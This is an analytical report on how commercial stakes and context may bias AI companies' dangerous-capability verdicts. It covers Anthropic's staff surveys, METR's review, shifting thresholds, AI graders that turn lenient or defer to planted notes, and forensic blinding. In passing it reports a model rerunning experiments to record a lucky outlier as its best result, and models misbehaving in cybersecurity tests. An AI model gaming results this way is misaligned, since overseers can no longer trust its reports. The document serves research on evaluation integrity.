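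Drift towards alarm makes "crossed" verdicts less reliable. In the earlier invented example, a "crossed" verdict is correct 57% of the time when the criterion is 1. If worried evaluators lower the criterion to 0.5, the verdict is correct only 43% of the time, and executives who notice this may start to ignore such verdicts. Per 1,000 models, the change adds about 120 false alarms and prevents about 18 missed dangers. That is worthwhile if a miss is at least six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. This may well be true for the worst weapons, but then the company should lower the criterion openly.

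There is little direct evidence that AI evaluators have drifted this way. METR, for example, doesn't seem determined to find danger. It halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But these are only a few findings, and METR published them knowing critics on both sides would read them.

Kalkar and colleagues worry about both "industry and ideological capture", and would have lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks need regulation. That limits the influence of an evaluator's priorities but doesn't correct a biased reading of test results. Back-checks can correct such a reading if another team can repeat the test, because they expose an exaggerated danger as readily as an overlooked one. For overall judgments, a company could ask evaluators with opposite expectations to assess the same evidence separately and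 publish both verdicts. The evaluators might still disagree, but readers could see how much the conclusion depended on who made it.

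## How AI companies have reached their threshold judgments

Outsiders can rarely trace a threshold judgment back to the staff answers and test results behind it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is an exception because the company published many of the results and let METR see the questions it had asked its staff. METR found several flaws that could have made the model look less capable than it was, but no sign that anyone had come under strong pressure.

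### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 verdict

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold for research ability if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have been strong evidence that the model lacked the ability, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On another task, it made code run 427 times faster using experimental software. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup.

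The company decided these tests no longer provided useful evidence and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's own area, given three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model work through long tasks). Eleven people called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

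Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic therefore contacted all five, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

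Anthropic had not decided in advance how many "yes" answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold, though it expected many for a model past the threshold. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users, while this one deliberately included people from other research and infrastructure roles. Anthropic had a fair reason for the change, since heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but it conceded that people with little experience of a model may not know what it can do. The median staff estimate was that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 100%, which was lower than in the earlier surveys.

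The respondents knew how their answers would be used because, according to METR, the survey's title named the safety level in question and its opening line described the survey as "one of our main inputs" on ruling that level in or out. The most important question appeared in a table whose label mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

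None of this reveals a launch date or a revenue forecast. But how Anthropic planned to use an answer has no bearing on whether a model can do a researcher's job, so it was task-irrelevant information. The label also showed respondents which answer the company expected.

The answer choices were also too coarse. Someone who saw a 1% chance that the model met the threshold would have given the same answer as someone who saw a 49% chance. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

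### METR's grades

METR graded each flaw by how much it mattered to the conclusion in Anthropic's Risk Report that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. A minor flaw was very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant flaw created real uncertainty about some claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical flaw would have made METR disagree with the conclusion.

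| Flaw | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of what AI can do in their own work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| AI might greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields | Significant |
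| Anthropic questioned only the people who had given higher-risk answers | Minor |
| The title, opening line and table label may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The Risk Report left out that the survey assumed only "modest" improvements to scaffolding | Minor |

One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had been "clearly answering something different". METR thought it would have been accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR (2026) lists the miscount in its original review but not in its updated one, because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest".

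METR gave the lower grade to the flaws most similar to contextual bias, which were in the survey's wording and follow-up. Hiding the survey's purpose from respondents might have fixed the wording, but it would not have made a range of 0% to 50% a useful estimate. METR wrote that without evidence from outside the Risk Report, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have classed some of the flaws as critical.

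METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five people. It found no reason in the summaries to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but METR also noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the Risk Report's evidence could not establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the way the company reached it, because the months of public use came after Anthropic had decided to release the model.

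The stakes of this verdict were also low. A "crossed" verdict would have required security measures that Anthropic already had, along with a report making the case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write such reports for more capable models anyway, so as not to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments". Because little depended on the answer, the flaws in the survey are poor evidence that commercial stakes influence judgments. The promise is a sensible protection, because it is less tempting to distort a verdict when the safeguards will be applied regardless of the result.

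### How an honest follow-up can bias a survey

Anthropic had good reason to go back to people whose answers contradicted each other, but it went back only to those who had given high answers. This selective follow-up can bias a result even if everyone is honest and nobody feels pressure.

Suppose 4 of 16 staff believe a model can replace a researcher, and a quarter of the believers and a quarter of the other 12 misread the question and give the opposite answer. Three believers and three of the others then say "yes". The company talks to these six, and the three who misread the question correct their answers. The count falls to three, although four people hold this view, because the company doesn't talk to the ten who said "no", including the fourth believer.

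| Whom the company questions again | Final number of "yes" answers (true number: 4) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 |
| Only those who said "yes" | 3 |
| Only those who said "no" | 7 |
| Everyone | 4 |

In this example, questioning only the "yes" group brings the total closer to the truth, from two too high to one too low. But the remaining error can only make the model look safer, because only the unwelcome answers were checked again.

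The distortion in the real survey was probably small. If nobody truly believed that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, then 5 of 16 people, or about a third, answered mistakenly. If mistakes were as common in the other direction, a single believer had about a one in three chance of being among the 11 people whom nobody questioned, and two believers had only about a one in ten chance of both being among them.

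This calculation assumes that the conversations corrected mistakes without changing anyone's opinion. But Anthropic says that some of the five became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of the other 11 might have become more optimistic if someone had asked them to reflect too.

### Mythos Preview and the officer's judgment

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic published the answers without questioning anyone again, but said the numbers would probably fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model.

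The earlier survey doesn't justify this expectation. Its numbers fell after a dialogue with people whose answers could only go down, and a dialogue with all 18 respondents might have moved some answers up.

The question also seems to be a poor measure of progress. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6, yet the share of staff who gave high answers hardly changed, from five of 16 to at most five of 18. Staff estimates of the gain in their own productivity rose much more, from a median of twofold with Opus 4.6 to an average of about fourfold with Mythos Preview. The samples are small and included different kinds of staff, so this may be partly chance. Another possibility is that people's idea of a researcher's job changes as models take over parts of it.

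By then Anthropic had adopted its higher threshold for automated research, which a model could not meet just by being able to replace entry-level researchers. The company treated the survey only as supporting evidence.

Anthropic based the verdict mainly on its staff's extensive everyday use of Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It called this a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed how their research was going. The company thought the judgment was well informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult" to show others its basis. Judgments of this kind most need protection from commercial stakes and are the hardest to protect, since the same officer also helps approve release plans.

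Anthropic gave some examples to clarify the officer's reasoning. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial, and a user found four factual errors in it, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement, and then recorded an outlier as its new best result. A good researcher would not work like this, but Anthropic found the examples by searching reports of problems, so they can't show how often the model did a researcher's work well. Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 also described some ordinary uses of the model inside the company.

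One measure suggested that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index, and its models' progress on that index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the earlier period ends and the later one begins. Under the policy, a doubling of the pace counts only if automated research caused it.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the recent advances and concluded that AI had contributed little to those advances. It called these interviews its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It also argued that making each researcher four times as productive would speed up overall progress less than twofold, partly because testing new ideas takes computing power.

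These are good arguments, although researchers may overestimate their own part in a discovery. The procedure is as one-sided as the follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic treats steady progress on the index as enough to rule out an acceleration caused by AI and investigates the causes only if progress speeds up, so the investigation can lower the company's estimate but not raise it. If AI were doing much more of the research while other sources of progress dwindled, the index could still look normal.

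Anthropic did look for some errors that made its models seem weaker. While testing Mythos Preview, it found that a software bug had limited models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once. It fixed the bug, retested Opus 4.6 and published the new scores, which did not change its earlier verdicts. In a separate assessment of whether Mythos Preview might act against its developers' wishes, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed no significant risk with this model, but that the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable ones. These disclosures suggest that Anthropic was not interested only in reassuring results.

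### Thresholds that move

A company can also change a verdict by redefining what counts as dangerous. In one test of Opus 4.6, biologists with PhDs used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures in them, up to 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 would have been an important warning sign. After more analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now had to be more helpful before its result counted as a warning sign.

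The change made no difference to the verdict on Opus 4.6, because the biologists who used it averaged 6.6 failures. Those who used the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6, which was closer to the old mark. But they had four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6 group had three, so it is hard to tell which model helped more.

The wording of a threshold mattered more in June, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the line for novel biological weapons, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against it came from a harmless exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, planned how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without an expert in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans, which the teams finished in 16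 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

However, experts found that the model rarely came up with anything truly new, preferred complicated designs, and continued with plans even after it had found flaws in them. Anthropic also expected the model to perform worse in real research than in short tests.

Anthropic wrote in the same document that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On a literal reading, that would have crossed the threshold in place until May, when Anthropic raised it from significant help to replacing a world-leading specialist.

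The timing looks bad, even though Anthropic had already applied the higher bar to Mythos Preview in April. The company wrote the threshold and then judged its own model against it within about a month, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it clarified the threshold or changed it for its own convenience.

At least one revision has made a threshold cover more models. In February, Anthropic also replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with one aimed at models that could sabotage important work, and Anthropic believes that several of its past models would have met the new version.

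Anthropic repeated the rice exercise in late summer with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. This time the teams with specialists scored slightly higher on average, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because of the weaknesses it had seen in Mythos 5. Both exercises had too few teams to show whether a model makes specialists unnecessary.

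The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous abilities used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that the model's weaknesses were "somewhat more pronounced" in that version than in the released one. Since these weaknesses were the reason for the "not crossed" verdict, the difference would have made that verdict more likely. Anthropic said that this modestly reduced its confidence, and that it had seen similar weaknesses in the released model.

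| Model and date | Judgment | How sure Anthropic was |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not crossed for automated research | The case was more tenuous than for any earlier model |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not crossed for automated research | Less confident than for any earlier model |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not crossed for novel biological weapons | Much less clear than for earlier models |
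| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Not crossed for either | Some uncertainty about weapons; early signs of possible acceleration in research |

A careful company might well write such a series of verdicts as its models approached a threshold, but so could a company whose decision criterion rose a little with each model. Anthropic, aware of this danger, declined to treat one of its biology tests as strong evidence because comparing each model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which small steps hide the crossing of an important threshold. The series continued in November with the "not crossed" verdict on Mythos 5.2.

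Companies also base new judgments directly on earlier ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes). This saves work when assessing a weaker model, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

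Outside review could break such a chain. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models up to July 15, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Trust had not requested one and recommends that it at least do so next time. METR's later review was less reassuring than Anthropic's own about the July models and automated research, which suggests how much outside review can matter.

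### Verdicts that cost something

AI companies have also made decisions that went against their commercial interests. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic later described its treatment of Opus 4.6 as similarly cautious. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and then rated the model "Critical".

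Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, which probably cost it more than any of its threshold judgments up to then. It was the first time the company had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. The decision shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up sales because a model was dangerous. But it was a release decision rather than a threshold judgment, so it doesn't show whether the evaluators were unbiased when they judged that the same model had not crossed the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research.

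In June, Anthropic again took a precaution that its verdict did not require. It had judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but it still restricted frontier biology research in Fable 5, the public version. A "crossed" verdict would therefore have changed less than it might seem. Such precautions protect the public if a verdict is wrong, and reduce the pressure on evaluators. But the "not crossed" verdict remains on the record, and the company may rely on it when assessing the next model.

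In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the alignment risk from its models from "very low" to "low" because it had become more uncertain after disclosing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It kept the estimate at "low" for Mythos 5.1 in September. Raising the estimate was an unwelcome admission, but Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, so the change probably hurt its reputation somewhat and had little effect on its revenue. The incidents were also already public, which would have made "very low" hard to defend.

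These cases show that commercial stakes don't always decide the outcome. They are much weaker evidence against drift, because a biased evaluator will still call an obviously dangerous model dangerous. In the earlier invented example, evaluators whose criterion had drifted from 1 to 1.5 still said "crossed" for 69% of dangerous models. A company with that much bias would regularly reach verdicts that hurt it commercially, and could cite them as proof of its independence. The bias would do harm in cases near the threshold, where a "not crossed" verdict looks defensible with or without it.

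It is also not always clear which verdict benefits a company. A finding of danger can delay a launch, but it is also evidence to customers and investors that the model is powerful. Anthropic announced in November, in a filing for prospective investors, that it had met its threshold for automated research, and some of those investors may have taken this as good news. Evaluators who know the commercial stakes could therefore drift towards finding that a threshold has been crossed if they think this would raise the company's value. In most cases, the prospect of a delay or a more restricted product probably influences them more, because their colleagues would feel the effects immediately.

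To measure drift, someone would have to show the same evidence to evaluators who know the stakes and to others who don't. The published record contains only one verdict on each model, from people inside the company, most of whom could see its commercial position. This record is also a biased sample of companies' work. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic shared the questions, the first answers and an account of the follow-up. If a company published only its final verdict, outsiders would find fewer flaws, even if the process behind it was poor.

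## AI systems as graders

An AI agent that works on a long task leaves a transcript of everything it did. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded but Not Immune* that agents now produce more transcripts than people can read, so another language model increasingly decides whether the agent succeeded. Dangerous capability tests produce the same kind of transcript, so grades given by a model can become part of the evidence on whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold.

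A program that checks whether code runs gives the same result whatever anyone says about the launch, but a language model reads instructions before it grades. If the evaluator explains in them what the test is for, that could influence the grade. Anthropic told staff in its survey about Opus 4.6 how it would use their answers, and an evaluator could easily include similar information in a grader's instructions.

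### Telling a grader what its verdict will lead to

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three graders: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The graders labelled 1,520 responses "safe" or "unsafe". The responses included harmless answers, refusals, plainly harmful answers and borderline ones, such as an explanation, without safety advice, of which household chemicals react. Most were responses to requests from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections of harmful prompts, and the rest were responses to ordinary questions.

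Each grader judged every response four times, once with neutral instructions and three times with a short passage about the consequences of the scores. The passage said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

Three graders, three consequences, four kinds of response and two collections (HarmBench and WildGuard) give 72 comparisons with the neutral instructions. Gupta and colleagues report that verdicts became no stricter in 58 of them, but their detailed results add up to 56. Verdicts became more lenient in 46 and did not change in 10.

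| Stated consequence | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter | Average change in the share called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | 19 | 3 | 2 | −2.2 points |
| Low scores lead to withdrawal | 15 | 3 | 6 | −1.3 points |
| High scores lead to wide release | 12 | 4 | 8 | −1.2 points |

In six of the ten comparisons that showed no change, the grader had labeled nothing unsafe under the neutral instructions, so it could not have become more lenient.

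The average shift was only about 1.6 percentage points, but it was larger for borderline responses. DeepSeek-R1 rated 33% of the borderline HarmBench responses unsafe under neutral instructions and 23% when a high score would lead to wide release. A grader that accounted for the consequences should have become stricter. Gupta and colleagues suspect that any mention of high stakes makes these models lenient.

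Perhaps any extra text would have had some effect. The neutral instructions were a single sentence, and nobody tested a neutral passage as long as the ones about consequences. The effect also came almost entirely from HarmBench, where grading became more lenient in 30 of 36 comparisons. On WildGuard, it became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13. Gupta and colleagues calculate that so many lenient results would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, but they treat the comparisons as independent. Each neutral run served as the baseline for three comparisons, so one unusually strict run could make all three look lenient.

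A search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no sign that it had considered the consequences. This result is hard to trust because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search itself may have failed.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, give better evidence that a grader's explanations can hide a bias. They asked two older models to choose the better of two answers, and labelled one as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. On one set of questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and 42% when it was dated 1950. Neither model ever mentioned the dates when explaining its choices, and both cited qualities such as clarity instead. The models had been asked only for a brief reason,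 but evaluators can't rely on such reasons to reveal what influenced a verdict.

### Which way graders lean

Leniency in Gupta's experiment made models look safer, but in a capability test it would make them look more dangerous, because the grader would accept failed attacks as successes. Gupta and colleagues did not test this kind of grading, so it is unclear whether a sentence about a launch would raise or lower a capability score.

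Evaluators can also influence a grader through the worked examples in its instructions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples. Two people judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

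| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58% | 64% |
| Two of each (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each (second set) | 55% | 66% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86% | 83% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples skewed towards acceptance raised the grader's acceptance rate about 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards rejection hardly changed it. With the first set of examples, the grader wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected seven. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards acceptance, which the first set reinforced and the second offset. But with balanced examples the grader accepted about as many answers as people did, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

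The experiment covers one small grader and one skewed set in each direction, and the accepting set also contained a different mix of questions. Still, evaluators might easily make this mistake, since a successful attack is a natural example to show a grader. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for graders of computer-using agents, also found that graders err towards acceptance. In about two thirds of their errors, they accepted an unfinished task.

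Other instructions have the opposite effect. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), telling graders to be strict lowered their average scores by 0.75 on one task and 0.61 on another, while telling them to be lenient changed the scores by less than 0.1.

The experiment by Brown and colleagues comes closest to grading a capability test. Their four graders, including Claude Opus 4.7, read an agent's transcript and could run code or query a database to check its work. Brown and colleagues then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the transcript and reached the opposite of the grader's original verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the graders' correct verdicts, depending on the grader and the dataset. On four of the five datasets, it was easier to make a grader fail good work than pass bad work. In a capability test, failing good work would hide a dangerous ability.

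In about 70% of the cases where the note led the Claude graders to a wrong verdict, they had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the expert. They were also more likely to change a correct verdict in runs where they had investigated for longer. This resembles what happens when human examiners know an earlier verdict, and it suggests that better tools won't make a grader independent.

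### Measuring the bias with paired runs

Because graders differ so much, evaluators need to test the one they use with the instructions they plan to give it. A fresh run of a language model keeps nothing from earlier runs, so they can run it on the same transcripts with and without a sentence about the launch. This is much harder with people, who may remember the transcripts and can't forget the launch date.

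Irrelevant cues, such as a made-up citation or a claim that most people preferred one answer, can bias AI graders. Simply comparing verdicts with and without a cue would overstate this bias, because graders sometimes change their verdicts for no apparent reason. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured these chance changes by sending the same prompts twice. On one set of questions, Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9% of its verdicts and GPT-6.1 Sol about 2%. They then subtracted the chance changes from the changes that followed a cue.

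Across twelve tests, the median grader from 2026 reacted wrongly to about 10 more prompts per 100 than expected by chance. The five graders from that year ranged from 8.6 to 11.3. In eleven tests, a wrong reaction meant changing a verdict because of a cue. In the twelfth, it meant keeping a verdict after the researchers had broken the better answer's reasoning.

None of these tests mentioned stakes, so the figure of 10 does not predict how a launch date would affect a grader. Some biases have also weakened. For two graders from 2024, swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, but for those from 2026 it changed at most 6. The graders in Gupta's experiment were older open models, and newer ones may react less, or differently, to a sentence about consequences.

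Suppose a grader reads 400 transcripts and marks 120 of them as successful attacks. The evaluators run the grader three more times and count how many verdicts differ from the first run.

| Instructions in the later run | Success changed to failure | Failure changed to success | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Neutral sentence added | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Launch date added | 22 | 6 | 28 |

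The launch date changes 20 more verdicts than a plain repetition does, or 5 in every 100. It also lowers the success rate from 30% to 26%, which makes the model look less capable. With the launch date, 22 verdicts change from success to failure and 6 from failure to success. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

The run with a neutral sentence shows whether the date affects verdicts or whether any added text would have the same effect. Lukassen and colleagues included such a control when they tested models that return probabilities instead of text. Notes saying that an assistant belonged to a minority group changed no more verdicts than a note saying it was a software engineer, so the apparent prejudice was probably a reaction to having any note. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 graders and found that rewording a request changes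 some verdicts. It also recommends comparing the result with a repeated run.

These checks are cheap. In Lukassen's study, 1,000 judgments by a 2026 grader cost about $0.30 to $7. Grading long agent transcripts would cost more, but still far less than having experts reread them.

If the launch date does affect the grader, evaluators can delete it from the instructions, which is more reliable than telling the grader to ignore it. When Brown and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews, the false note still overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18% without the warning. They also knew which kind of note to guard against when they wrote the warning.

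Brown and colleagues nevertheless argue against blinding graders to earlier reviews. When Sonnet's own verdict was wrong, the note contradicting it was right, and it led Sonnet to correct 30% of these errors. The warning cut this to 12%. About a third of the corrections across their experiments came from better investigation, such as running a check that the grader had skipped the first time. This is a fair argument for showing a grader a specific concern that it can check. It is a weaker argument for showing it an expert's verdict, because evaluators who also considered that verdict themselves would count it twice. It is no reason to mention a launch date, which can't draw attention to anything in the transcript.

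### What editing the instructions does not fix

A grader may favour its own developer's models even when nobody tells it which model it is grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers with the names hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed the same answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was almost three positions. Models gave their developer's two answers a similar advantage. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, so hiding them is not an effective remedy.

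The models may have ranked answers higher for matching their own standards of good medicine. Ansari and colleagues had not yet finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so they could not say whose rankings were best.

Other studies find less self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that graders scored their own family of models more leniently, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a grader's own model in data from earlier experiments. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a grader whether a text is its own can shift its verdict in either direction.

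Removing a model's name may not hide its identity from a grader. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) replaced the names of genes with codes before asking a language model to rank them as drug targets, and compared the result with a run that showed the names. Hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20. But Cuccarese warns that other details can reveal a gene's identity, such as an unusually high mutation rate in one cancer. A model's style or way of working might similarly reveal its identity to a grader.

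A more direct safeguard is to choose a grader from a different developer. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) excluded every pair in which the grader and the tested model had the same provider. An AI company might not want to send a competitor transcripts of an unreleased model, but it could run another developer's open model on its own computers. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of graders from several developers.

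Such a panel may be less independent than it looks. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to mislead both the ordinary language models and the models that return probabilities. Three graders that agree may therefore all have made the same mistake, as three fingerprint examiners can.

Transcripts can also contain cues, even when the instructions don't. When Brown and colleagues placed their false note in the middle of a transcript instead, it had roughly half the effect. A tested model's statement that it has completed a task could influence the grader in the same way, and evaluators can't delete every such remark without removing evidence of what the model did.

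People still choose the grader, write its instructions and decide whether to believe its scores. If rewording the instructions changes some verdicts, evaluators who know the launch date could try several wordings and keep the one that gives the convenient answer, perhaps without realizing it. They can limit this by fixing the instructions before running the grader on any results from the new model, and by recording every version they try.

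## How forensic laboratories and clinical trials blind their examiners

Human examiners can't forget what they have heard, so forensic laboratories that want to limit bias control what their examiners learn and when. They use several procedures, which address different sources of bias. The fingerprint that led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield shows what each procedure could and couldn't have done.

### Case managers

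A case manager reads the whole file, talks to the police and decides which tests the evidence needs. The examiner gets only the information those tests require. In the Mayfield case, a manager would have given the examiner the images of the print and mentioned that it came from a plastic bag, because the surface is relevant to the analysis. The manager would have withheld Mayfield's religion and his legal work for a convicted terrorist, and would have taken any calls from investigators.

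Blinding keeps irrelevant facts about the crime and the suspect from examiners. It would not have prevented the FBI from wrongly matching Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings, because the examiners made the match before they knew his religion. But it might have made them more willing to reconsider when the Spanish police disagreed.

The case manager still knows everything about the case, and could bias the work by choosing what to test or by accidentally revealing information to the examiner. The manager also can't hide the suspect's fingerprint, because the examiner has to see it.

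### Judging the trace first

An examiner who has seen a suspect's print may start to find its features in the blurry print from the crime scene. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a remedy for the same problem in DNA analysis. The analyst first interprets the sample from the crime scene, estimates how many people contributed to it, and writes down which genetic markers would include or exclude someone. If the victim's DNA should be in the sample, the analyst sees the victim's profile next. The laboratory then calculates how many people in the population would fit the remaining DNA, and the analyst sees suspects' profiles only after that calculation.

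Under this procedure, analysts may change their first interpretation as often as they like if they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, since a record makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, would have worked like this on the print from Madrid:

1. The examiner studies the print from the bag alone, marks its features and records how certain each one is, for instance with green, yellow and red.
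2. The examiner files this record.
3. The examiner sees Mayfield's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first reading, but only within limits.

Dror and colleagues suggest several possible limits on changes. A laboratory could cap their number, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also base the limits on the examiner's original confidence. Examiners could revise doubtful features fairly freely, but the laboratory could require a blind review by a colleague before they changed a feature marked as certain, or forbid the change.

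After seeing Mayfield's print, the FBI's examiner, Green, changed five of the seven features in the original reading. A ban on changes would have preserved four correct readings and one error. Letting Green add but not delete features would have protected the original seven, but it would also have allowed all the new ones, which made up at least eight of the 15 features on the final chart. The effect of the confidence rule would have depended on how sure Green was at the start.

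According to Dror, the FBI laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of the Mayfield case. But the approach only reduces the suspect's influence on how examiners read the evidence from the crime scene. An examiner who already knows about a confession could be biased from the first step. The approach also doesn't protect against coincidence, such as the real resemblance between Mayfield's print and the one on the bag.

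### Putting everything else in order

A pathologist or a crime scene investigator may have no suspect's sample to compare with the evidence. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to such work by ordering all the information in a case. Experts start with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to push them towards a conclusion.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a worksheet. The user lists each piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on the three criteria, and notes how to limit any harm. Low ratings are better, so the user rates subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance. The table gives some of the suggested ratings for fingerprint work.

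| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer's ranking of similar prints | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Suspect's background | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Another examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Almost everything except the crime-scene print scores 4 or 5 for biasing power, so irrelevance mostly determines the order of the items. The examiner needs the suspect's print and sees it second, but doesn't need to see the last three items at all.

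The computer's ranking is harder to deal with, because examiners may need it but tend to favour the print at the top. Quigley-McBride et al. suggest that a colleague run the search and shuffle the results. The examiner records a decision on the shuffled prints, then sees the ranking and has to justify any change of mind.

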